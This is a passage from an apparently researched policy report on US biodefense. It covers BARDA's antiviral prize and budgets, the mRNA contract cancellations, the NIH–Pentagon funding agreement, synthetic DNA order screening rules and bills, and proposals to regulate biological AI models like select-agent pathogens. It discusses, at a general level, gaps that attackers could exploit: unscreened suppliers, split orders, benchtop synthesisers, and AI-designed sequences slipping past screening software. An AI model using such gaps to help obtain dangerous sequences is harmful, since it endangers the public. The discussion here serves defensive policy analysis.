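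*Broad-spectrum drugs* act on several related viruses. BARDA launched a $100 million prize for them in early 2026, and Health Tech World's *BARDA funds US$100m antiviral prize with Start2* (2025) noted that entrants could use AI. In August BARDA raised the total to $150 million and named nine first-stage winners, who receive $2.5 million each (ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026)). They are working on two virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, and no broad-spectrum drug has FDA approval for either family. The last stage of the prize, as ASPR (2026) described it at the launch, ends with an application to begin human trials, so even the winner would be years from a licence. An attacker might also engineer a virus to resist these drugs. Drugs that act on human proteins the virus needs are harder to evade but may have more side effects.

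*Rapid vaccines* use a method that developers can adapt once they know a new agent's sequence. They could end an epidemic but would come too late for the first people infected.

*Masks* need no such adaptation. A well-fitting respirator filters out particles whatever germ they carry, so it can protect people from the first day. Research on better masks is also of almost no use to an attacker. The same is true of *air cleaning* with filters or ultraviolet light, which also doesn't require people to remember to wear anything. Neither helps against contaminated food, and stockpiled respirators do little good until people have them.

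| Defence | What defenders must know about the agent | Help to attackers | Is it within BARDA's remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-spectrum drugs | Its family, or the illness it causes | Some | Yes |
| Rapid vaccines | Its genetic sequence | Some | Yes |
| Masks | That it spreads through the air | Very little | Marginal; CDC tests and approves respirators, and the stockpile buys them |
| Air cleaning | That it spreads through the air | Very little | Largely outside it; mainly a matter for building owners and regulators |

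The case for giving defence a head start is therefore strongest for masks and air cleaning, the two technologies that BARDA does least about. BARDA has done some work on masks, including a small design competition in 2021 with the part of CDC that approves respirators. But ASPR's multiyear budget has no line for air cleaning, and in fiscal 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment. People who find the argument convincing should ask BARDA to fund drugs and vaccines, and look elsewhere for support for masks and air cleaning.

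### How far the money goes

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave BARDA $1.05 billion for advanced research and development and $850 million for Project BioShield. BARDA also manages most of ASPR's $308 million for pandemic flu. The three accounts total $2.21 billion.

ASPR estimates that BARDA needs $37.1 billion for 2025 to 2029. It calculates the funding gap by assuming that funding stays at the president's 2026 request, which was lower than what Congress later provided. The last row below uses the amount Congress provided.

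| Assumption | Funding for 2025–29, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Funding stays at the 2026 request | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Funding stays at the 2026 law | 11.0 | 26.2 |

Even on the more generous assumption, BARDA would get only about 30% of what ASPR thinks it needs. The shortfall is proportionally larger for 2027 alone. ASPR estimates that year's need at $13.7 billion, and the administration has requested about $1.8 billion, including staff costs that it wants to move to another budget line.

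These estimates are closer to a wish list than a budget. ASPR's experts made them without considering what else the government has to pay for, and BARDA could hardly spend about six times its 2026 budget well in a single year. Almost $14 billion of the total is for pandemic flu, much of it for factories and better vaccines. The estimates also leave out the emergency money that Congress usually provides once a crisis has begun, but that money comes too late to pay for the years of development a product needs beforehand.

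BARDA has very little money for the products most relevant to an unfamiliar engineered agent. For 2026, Congress set aside $10 million, under 1% of BARDA's $1.05 billion, for "Disease X", the usual name for a future epidemic whose cause nobody has yet identified. The administration's 2027 request includes no Disease X funding. BARDA has a separate budget line for products that work against many threats, but the 2026 request for it was only $43 million, half of what it had in 2025. ASPR estimates that line needs $4.9 billion in 2027.

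### The mRNA cancellations

On 5 August 2025, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of a virus, so developers can target a new virus mostly by changing the sequence. That makes mRNA vaccines look like one of the most useful technologies against an unknown agent.

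Kennedy, the health secretary, said the vaccines did not protect effectively against upper airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that their risks outweighed their benefits for these viruses. He also argued that a single mutation could make them ineffective, and said the money would go to safer and broader vaccines. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave a different reason a week later, saying the technology was promising but had failed to win the public's trust.

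Many scientists objected strongly. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, called it the most dangerous public health decision he had seen in 50 years. Researchers pointed out that COVID-19 vaccines had mainly helped by preventing severe illness and death, even when they failed to stop infection. Viruses also mutate to escape other kinds of vaccine, and mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to update.

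The scientists' argument is stronger. HHS's case would justify funding other vaccines too, but not abandoning the fastest option. HHS's preferred alternative includes vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses. One of these, an NIH flu vaccine, protected animals against a wide range of strains, and NIH planned larger human trials for 2026. It may work, but it wouldn't protect against an engineered virus from another family. Bhattacharya's point about trust is harder to dismiss, since a vaccine doesn't protect people who refuse it. But officials also reduce that trust when they call a vaccine unsafe.

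The cancellations are evidence that BARDA funding is unreliable, though the headline figure somewhat overstates the problem. Some of the 22 projects were proposals that BARDA had not yet funded, and HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish. But HHS ended contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from ModeX's contract, and told the Global Health Investment Corporation to stop making venture investments in mRNA companies. In May 2025, HHS had also cancelled an award of about $590 million that it had made to Moderna that January for a pandemic flu vaccine.

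BARDA kept working with some partners it had disappointed. Emory, for example, was among the nine winners of the antiviral prize a year later. The danger for a partner is that a health secretary can turn against a whole technology, even when the partner's project is going well. A company planning to work with BARDA for a decade would be wise to have another source of money, or a product that does not depend on one technology.

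### NIH money through the Department of War

News emerged in September 2026 that NIH had agreed to pay the Pentagon to develop medical countermeasures. Bhattacharya signed for NIH, and Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary who ran ASPR in the first Trump administration, signed for the Pentagon.

The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* uses orders through which NIH sends money for a particular project. Kadlec's office then awards contracts or grants for drugs, diagnostics or protective equipment. The agreement does not list vaccines, though it allows "other medical countermeasures". NIH has the final say on requirements for civilian products, and Kadlec's office has the final say on those for troops. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

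It does not name a sum. The money would come from NIH's infectious disease institute, which has $6.6 billion for 2026, and the agreement runs for ten years, according to *NIH to use part of its budget*. Nature's *Revealed* (2026) reported that projects worth hundreds of millions of dollars would move. *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (Mauroni, 2026) cites Nature's reporting that the plan shrank from $1.9 billion to $700 million. Even $700 million is two-thirds of BARDA's research and development budget.

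Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said it would be "outrageous" to take money from disease research while the military was short of cash because of war (Gould, *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use*, 2026). Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House official, argues in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (2026) that the terms allow practically unlimited transfers. He is right about the total, but each order must fit NIH's legal powers, so the Pentagon could not spend the money on ammunition. HHS and the Pentagon already had an arrangement for joint work on countermeasures, and Mauroni sees no need for another except as a way to move money out of HHS.

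There is a reasonable case for the agreement. The Pentagon has its own biological defence programme and the experienced contracting staff that ASPR relied on during COVID-19. The agreement also covers protective equipment, which BARDA mostly leaves to others. The Pentagon can pass purchases made for NIH on to states and private organisations.

BARDA depends on NIH for new candidates, so the agreement could affect it even though it is not a party and loses no money directly. NIH had already begun to move away from this work. Its infectious disease institute told staff to remove references to "pandemic preparedness", according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. If the Pentagon takes over promising candidates, some may reach BARDA later, or in a form that suits healthy young soldiers better than children or pregnant women.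 BARDA and the Pentagon could also pay for similar drugs without knowing it, because the agreement covers "advanced development", which is BARDA's job, but gives BARDA no seat at the quarterly meetings. A company with an early AI-designed drug may therefore need to ask both Kadlec's office and BARDA which of them would pay for the final trials.

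## How does screening of synthetic DNA orders work, and who enforces it?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders by checking what a customer wants, and who the customer is, before shipping. Screening gives the government a chance to stop an attack when somebody orders the DNA, while BARDA's drugs and vaccines would help people after one. For most of the past two decades, the United States left screening to the companies. In November 2026 the White House made it a condition of federal research money, but the main duties have not begun and will not apply to people who don't take that money.

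### Why the supplier is a good place to check

A digital design is harmless until somebody turns it into DNA or RNA, known as *nucleic acids*. Most laboratories buy these from a supplier. A scientist sends the supplier a sequence of letters, each standing for one *nucleotide*, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it.

The danger became obvious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups were writing screening software that suppliers could choose to use, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

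Screening works whichever AI model gave the advice, even a downloaded one that its developer can't monitor. It doesn't help against someone who steals a pathogen or collects it from nature. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are also many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

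### What happens to an order

A careful supplier handles an order roughly like this:

1. *Sequence comparison.* Software compares each stretch of the order with databases of known organisms. It flags the order if the closest match is a *sequence of concern*, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
2. *Customer check.* The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether the institution exists. A flagged order calls for more, including evidence that the customer has a legitimate use for the material.
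3. *Follow-up.* A biologist looks at the flagged stretch and may ask the customer what it is for, or whether the institution's safety committee has approved the work.
4. *Decision.* The supplier ships the order or refuses it. If the answers are worrying, it reports the customer to the FBI.
5. *Records.* The supplier keeps the details for years, so that investigators can trace the material later.

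Most of the skilled work is in the third step, because many flags are harmless. These flags come from shared ancestry rather than chance, since there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, and two unrelated ones will practically never be identical. Related organisms inherit many of the same genes, and a dangerous bacterium shares much of its ordinary cell machinery with harmless relatives. (BioWatch had the same trouble with *Francisella*.) Suppliers may therefore exempt sequences that match a listed agent but pose no known risk, according to guidance on the 2024 rules in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025).

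AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software. Developers have since patched their tools, but in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) still sees an urgent need for other approaches.

### From advice to a condition of funding

HHS published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in November 2009 and the final version in 2010. The guidance, which was voluntary, asked suppliers to check their customers and to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order with the pathogens and toxins on the federal select agent list.

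HHS revised the guidance in October 2023, extending it to RNA and single-stranded DNA and adding advice for customers, resellers and the makers of *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. HHS (2023) also wanted screening to expand over time to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they come from a listed agent. The length of sequence that suppliers compare was to fall from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026. A shorter length brings many smaller orders into screening but gives the software less sequence to compare.

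In April 2024, the White House science office, OSTP, issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden's AI order had called for. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. Agencies began writing this requirement into their contracts, as the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2025) shows. But suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and CDC drew up a form for this.

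The requirement for customers was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was mainly about *gain-of-function* research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but it also called for screening that the government could verify. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, strongly supported this aim.

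In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers with strong screening and customer checks, and that the government enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' word. It also proposed a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, because a customer rejected by one company can otherwise try another.

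The 90 days ran out in August 2025 with no new framework. ASPR told laboratories on its web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that agencies would revise or replace the existing framework, which gave suppliers little reason to spend money on complying with it. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking OSTP whether it planned tighter rules and what new powers it needed from Congress. The White House finished a related policy on high-risk research that July, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

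### What is in force in December 2026

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the fullest account. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a NIST-tested service, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

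| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| HHS guidance of 2023 | Voluntary. The new policy will supersede the relevant parts once it is fully in effect. |
| White House framework of 2024 | Replaced |
| National policy of November 2026 | Issued. Its duties start in stages and apply in full from October 2027. |
| A law that binds all suppliers | None. Bills are before Congress. |

The old framework is gone, the new purchasing rule has not yet taken effect, and a supplier that does not screen orders today breaks no general federal law. The 50-nucleotide standard will become mandatory about a year later than planned, and only for purchases by federally funded laboratories.

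Even so, the policy improves on the 2024 framework. NIST will test screening services and run surprise checks on suppliers, similar to the stress-testing that Biden's order once assigned to DHS. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was solid progress. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

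The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The act allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money, so a laboratory manager who knows about a breach could start a case even if no official has noticed it.

### Who stays outside the rule

The biggest gap is that companies, privately funded laboratories and hobbyists can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. Some suppliers that serve federal grantees may screen all their customers, since running two systems is awkward, but the policy only encourages this. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

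Screening already varies among firms, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes this inconsistency as a source of vulnerabilities. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so the value of having 90% of suppliers screen orders depends on how hard the other 10% are to find. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio sets goals for 2030 that take account of this. It wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The second goal is hard to reconcile with the new policy, under which the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Laboratories need the list to know where to buy, but it will also make unapproved suppliers easier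 to identify.

Benchtop synthesisers are a problem for screening because users can make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Under the new policy, the machine must block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement applies only to new machines. Gronvall notes that many older ones are already in laboratories, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer buy-backs or trade-ins but doesn't require them to.

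American rules also have limited force abroad. The policy can stop a federally funded laboratory from buying from an unapproved foreign supplier, but it can't control what that supplier sells to anyone else. Congress has so far paid more attention to the risk that Chinese suppliers could threaten national security than to whether foreign suppliers screen their orders. A House committee has repeatedly raised concerns about the DNA maker GenScript, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), and the U.S. Code section *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production* restricts what intelligence agencies may buy from Chinese biotechnology firms.

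Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries. If foreign firms have to screen in order to sell in the United States, many may screen everywhere, even without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. Access to the US market could be a strong incentive for large exporters, but not for a small firm that sells only in its own region.

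### What the bills would change

Congress has two quite different approaches in front of it, and the table sets them beside the November policy.

| Measure | Who would regulate | Who would be covered | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy (November 2026) | NIST, HHS and agencies that fund research | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and through them their suppliers | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility; False Claims Act cases |
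| H.R. 3029 (2025) | Nobody; NIST would develop voluntary standards | Nobody | None |
| S. 3741 (2026) | Commerce Department | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States | Court orders; damages of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations |

The first approach is research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, would have NIST study how to make screening more accurate and bring together companies, universities and customers to agree on good practice. The House leadership brought it up under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and the Senate received it on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50. Its supporters like that it avoids "heavy-handed regulation". The bill looks modest now that the White House has gone further, but it would authorise $5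 million a year for NIST, which has a lot of new work and no guaranteed funding for it.

The second approach is regulation. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and require it to review them at least every two years. Suppliers would face audits and surprise tests. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it could lose its approved status. Losing that status might hurt a firm more than $750,000 in damages would, because anyone with federal funds could buy only from compliant suppliers.

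S. 3741 also addresses customers splitting an order among several suppliers, a problem no company can fix alone because each sees only part of the order. The bill would have suppliers send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that could connect the parts without exposing customers' data. The Counterfactual's *S3741 and the Art of Not Dying* criticizes the bill for being too vague about who would run this system and for covering the sale of benchtop machines but not their use. The November policy is already stronger on the second point.

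The bill would also fail to cover American firms that sell only to foreign customers, because it defines a supplier by its sales to people in the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a final law to cover sales to both domestic and foreign customers.

A House bill with similar aims, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). A dispute over drug shortages in that committee helped block the renewal of ASPR's programmes. None of these bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is already asking the sponsors to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 for the next one. States may act sooner, and The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a California bill, AB 1864, with similar requirements.

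### Which department would enforce the rules?

HHS wrote the first guidance. It would also have become the regulator under the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, an earlier bill that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) credit as the first to propose mandatory screening. The main role has since moved to the Commerce Department, where NIST sets the standards and does the testing under the November policy. HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The FBI is one of the authorities that receive reports of flagged orders. Agencies that fund research, of which NIH is the largest in the life sciences, can cut off a grantee's money, and the Justice Department can sue.

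HHS does not appear to have said how many people will work on the list, but it shouldn't need many. If we guess that 100 suppliers apply in a year and that each application takes one person two weeks, that is 200 weeks of work, or between four and five full-time staff. HHS could manage this even after its job cuts. Policing the whole market would be much harder, because HHS would need inspectors, investigators and lawyers, as well as a legal power over private companies that it doesn't have. CDC, which is part of HHS, does have useful experience, because it already inspects laboratories that hold listed pathogens.

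NIST is the more worrying bottleneck. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy told *Science* that it had to do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether the money would come. H.R. 3029 would authorize $5 million but not appropriate it, and at $250,000 per employee that would pay for 20 people and nothing else. NIST is also not well suited to enforcement, because its staff are used to writing standards with companies, not punishing them. S. 3741 would partly solve the enforcement problem by having the Commerce secretary issue the rules and the attorney general go to court, with NIST as technical adviser.

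But the bill might also leave two overlapping systems in place. It would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines, but it might not replace the November policy, which is mandatory for anyone who takes federal money. Unless Congress says otherwise, a supplier could need both approval from Commerce under the law and a place on the HHS list under the policy. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome the bill partly because it would make OSTP review who is responsible for biosecurity across the government. That review would be a sensible time to resolve the overlap.

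DHS has no regulatory role in either scheme. Its customs officers could in principle intercept unscreened DNA from abroad, but they can't determine its sequence by looking at a tube of clear liquid or dry powder.

### Cost, privacy and competition

The companies that would have to obey a screening law are among those asking for one. Leading American DNA makers, Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported a June 2026 open letter in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies benefit because a check at the supplier makes preventing misuse depend somewhat less on their models. The DNA makers' reason is competition. A firm that pays biologists to review orders has higher costs and slower delivery than one that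 doesn't, and the preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage.

A reasonable concern about screening rules is that big companies may welcome them because small rivals can't afford to comply. A firm with a million orders can spread the cost of a compliance team much more thinly than a firm with a thousand. Hopkins, who favours mandatory rules, lists capture of the regulator by industry among the risks. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that a uniform standard makes capture less likely. Free screening software handles the first step for small firms, but they still need staff time for follow-up.

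Hovde and colleagues cite a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar return in the United States. The estimate relies on guesses about how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, but even if it overstates the benefits threefold, they would still exceed the costs.

Researchers mostly worry that screening will cause delays and paperwork and expose unpublished sequences, which can be worth a lot to a company or a researcher's career. The supplier already has to see a sequence to make it, so the added exposure is to outside screening services and the government. S. 3741 would shield customer information from public-records requests, and some software can compare sequences in encrypted form. To reduce delays, the bill would also allow faster review for universities and other institutions with good records.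 This is reasonable for most orders, but it is a weakness against insiders, who would benefit from their institution's reputation. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the November policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers, whom the government is not offering to pay.

Biosecurity groups tend to think the policy is too narrow and too easy for a later president to undo. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that "policy whiplash" between administrations would discourage firms from investing in screening. The 18 months after the May 2025 order support this warning, since a supplier that had rushed to meet the 2024 framework gained little over one that waited. Only a law would give firms much confidence that this won't happen again after the next election.

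Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and would put more resources into vaccines and hospital readiness. Screening hardly competes with these for money, though, since the $5 million a year that H.R. 3029 would authorise for NIST is about 0.14% of what ASPR received for 2026.

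## Could biological AI models be regulated as dangerous pathogens are?

Screening can catch a dangerous design when somebody orders the DNA. Another option is to control the biological AI models that could produce the design. The closest American precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which decides who may hold anthrax, Ebola virus and other dangerous agents. Officials couldn't simply extend its rules to AI, because software spreads far more easily than bacteria and the law covers only physical agents. But parts of the approach could work for unreleased models and for the data used to train them on what viruses do.

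### How the Select Agent Program works

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with white supremacist links, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 with a law requiring CDC to regulate transfers of listed agents. After the anthrax letters, a 2002 law extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses the agents, and gave the Agriculture Department authority over those that threaten crops and livestock.

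The program works as follows. The figures are from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024.

1. *Listing.* CDC lists agents and toxins that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department lists those that threaten animals and plants. They share responsibility for agents like anthrax that do both. CDC's criteria in the Federal Register include how contagious an agent is, what treatments exist, and how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it. The law requires a review of the list every two years, according to APHIS (2024), the Agriculture Department agency that does this work.
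2. *Registration.* A laboratory states which agents it wants, who will handle them, where, and for what purpose. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must normally renew at least every three years. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held one, 193 of them mainly under CDC and 37 under the Agriculture Department.
3. *Vetting.* The FBI searches its records on everyone who would have access. In all, 8,902 people had approval. The FBI identified 18 people that year whom the law bars from access, most often because they were in the country unlawfully.
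4. *A stricter tier.* "Tier 1" agents, such as Ebola and smallpox viruses, carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Laboratories that hold them must also assess whether staff are trustworthy and keep monitoring them. About half of registered organisations (119) work with Tier 1 agents.
5. *Inspection.* Inspectors return for each renewal and at least once in between, often unannounced. They made 196 inspections.
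6. *Transfer.* A laboratory needs approval before it sends or imports an agent, and the recipient must be registered. Officials approved 231 transfers.
7. *Incident reports.* Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. They reported no thefts, 9 losses and 273 releases, a category that includes possible exposures of staff. None of the releases made anyone ill.
8. *Penalties.* Officials can suspend or revoke a registration, or refer a case for fines or prosecution. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration carries up to five years in prison.

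The Federal Select Agent Program is less exposed to politics than most offices in this field, but it still needs annual funding. It issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, down from 197 in 2024. A 43-day lapse in funding limited its work that autumn, and it issued 88% of the year's reports on time, compared with all of them in 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

CDC can stop research even at a military laboratory. In July 2019 it halted research at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, the Pentagon's lead laboratory for medical biodefense. A flood the previous year had ruined the institute's steam plant for sterilising wastewater, and inspectors found problems with the chemical system that replaced it and with how staff followed safety procedures. The institute said that no disease-causing material had been found outside authorised areas, according to Williams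 in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. The Pentagon had to fix the problems to regain CDC's permission. Some work resumed that November, and CDC lifted the remaining restrictions in March 2020.

### Does it make anyone safer?

No worker at a registered laboratory has died from work with a listed agent since 2003, and program officials know of no illness among the public from such work. This is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because such deaths were rare before 2003 too and the count leaves out workers who fell ill and recovered. In 2008 Texas A&M University paid $1 million over violations that included failing to report a worker's *Brucella* infection. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that a registered Army laboratory in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax spores that its staff believed were dead, a mistake that years of inspections had not caught.

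What the program has stopped provides better evidence. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program's lessons for AI regulation, reports that the program suspended or revoked 10 registrations from 2003 to 2016, when about 300 organisations held one. Certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug, need special permission. Laboratories made 113 requests about such work between 2014 and 2021. Only 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials denied 8 of those because the results could have made a disease harder to control. Some of the denied experiments would presumably have gone ahead without the permission requirement.

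The burden on researchers is harder to measure. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of researchers who worked with listed agents said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades. A former CDC official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that a colleague faced a year's wait to register. Of the 15 new applications before the program in 2024, 12 dated from earlier years, including two from 2019. In the 2010 order that created Tier 1, reproduced by CustomsMobile, President Obama acknowledged that the government's oversight of this work could discourage research. But a 2015 literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the program had held back innovation, and organisations that gave up their registrations in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

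The program is probably worth the burden it imposes, partly because that burden falls on so few laboratories. But its remit is narrow, and its list doesn't cover laboratory equipment. GAO found that HHS and the Agriculture Department, which run the program, had sold 1,316 pieces of used laboratory equipment from 2022 to 2025 without assessing the biosecurity risk. GAO investigators with fake identities bought four pieces that experts considered risky, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. The list also leaves out most of the organisms that a hobbyist might work with. That gap may grow, since GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring in more under-resourced laboratories and well-meaning newcomers who lack safety training.

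### The same rules for a model

Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the program as a good precedent for licensing AI, mainly because it regulates research before there is a finished product. A dangerous model could leak while its developers are still training it, just as a pathogen could escape during an experiment. Their argument is about AI in general, but the comparison is closest for biological models. The table lists a possible AI counterpart for each part of the program.

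| Part of the program | Model weights | Training data | Use of a model on its developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Models that can do specified dangerous things, such as design a virus that evades immunity | Data that teach those abilities, such as measurements of how mutations affect a virus | Functions that ordinary users may not run |
| Registration | Organisations that store the weights, and the computers they use | Laboratories that produce or hold the data | Organisations that host the model |
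| Vetting | Staff who could copy the weights | Researchers who could download the data | Users, with lighter checks |
| Transfer control | Approval before the weights go to another registered organisation | Approval before the data leave a secure system | Little needed, since users never receive the model |
| Incident reports | Theft or leaks | Unexplained downloads | Attempted misuse; ways around the safeguards |

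About half of the program has no counterpart for AI models. Much of what inspectors check is biosafety, and model weights can't infect anyone. The security half carries over, since it involves knowing who has a dangerous pathogen or model and stopping others from getting it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The obvious difference is that AI models are easier to copy and share. Bacteria also copy themselves, so a thief could take a drop from a vial of anthrax and leave the inventory looking complete. But the thief would still need a laboratory, and could share the bacteria only by passing on a physical sample. A file of model weights can reach thousands of people in an afternoon, and *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a developer who has released everything will probably never be able to take it back. The best answer is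 to apply controls before release and keep the weights on the developer's servers, as most leading chatbot companies do. The most important safeguard is then the developer's computer security, which is a concern because universities are not known for strong security.

Dangerous abilities are also hard to list in advance. Scientists have known for more than a century that anthrax kills people, but a new model may have abilities its developers haven't noticed. The existing pathogen list already has this problem with engineered organisms. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says it has only 63 entries and predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated sequences that match none of them. Canada partly solves this by keeping a list but also requiring a licence for other potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on new engineered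 pathogens. Applicants must assess the risks themselves. An AI version could list a few abilities and require developers to test for them, whatever the model is called. This would require good tests that don't involve making a dangerous virus.

Another objection is that the dangerous models may already be public. Hundreds of biological models are already public, mostly without safeguards, and no rule will recall them. Pathogens also exist outside the program's control. Anthrax lives in soil, and in 2024 laboratories notified the program 1,484 times that they had identified a listed agent or toxin, often in samples from patients. The program is still useful because it makes the best strains and the easiest sources harder to reach. Rules for new models could do the same if those models turn out to be much better than the old ones, but the rules will achieve little if progress is slow, because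 the public models will be nearly as good.

Free speech law is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Pathogens have no such protection, but a law that forbade a university to publish a model would face a First Amendment challenge. The best counterargument comes from a 2001 case in which another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any ideas it expressed. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so the argument for restricting them based on what they do seems even stronger. But the courts have not settled the question for AI models. Requiring security for a hosted model would be legally safer than banning publication.

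The last problem is the statute, which Congress amended in December 2022 to mention release, theft and loss, but still only of an "agent or toxin", according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The program's rules do cover DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not a text file of the same sequence, let alone a model that might generate one. Congress would have to pass a new law, because CDC could not fix this by reinterpreting its powers, and a court would probably block the attempt. In the meantime, agencies that fund research could attach conditions to their grants, but those conditions would not cover private companies.

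The objections about copying and existing models are the most serious, and legal drafting cannot remove them. Because of them, requiring a licence to possess a model, with rules closely based on the program, would probably burden careful laboratories and do little about anyone who had already downloaded one. People now working on this problem have mostly proposed other approaches.

### Controlling the data

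The most developed alternative is to control the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with tighter controls at each higher level.

| Level | Example | Control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
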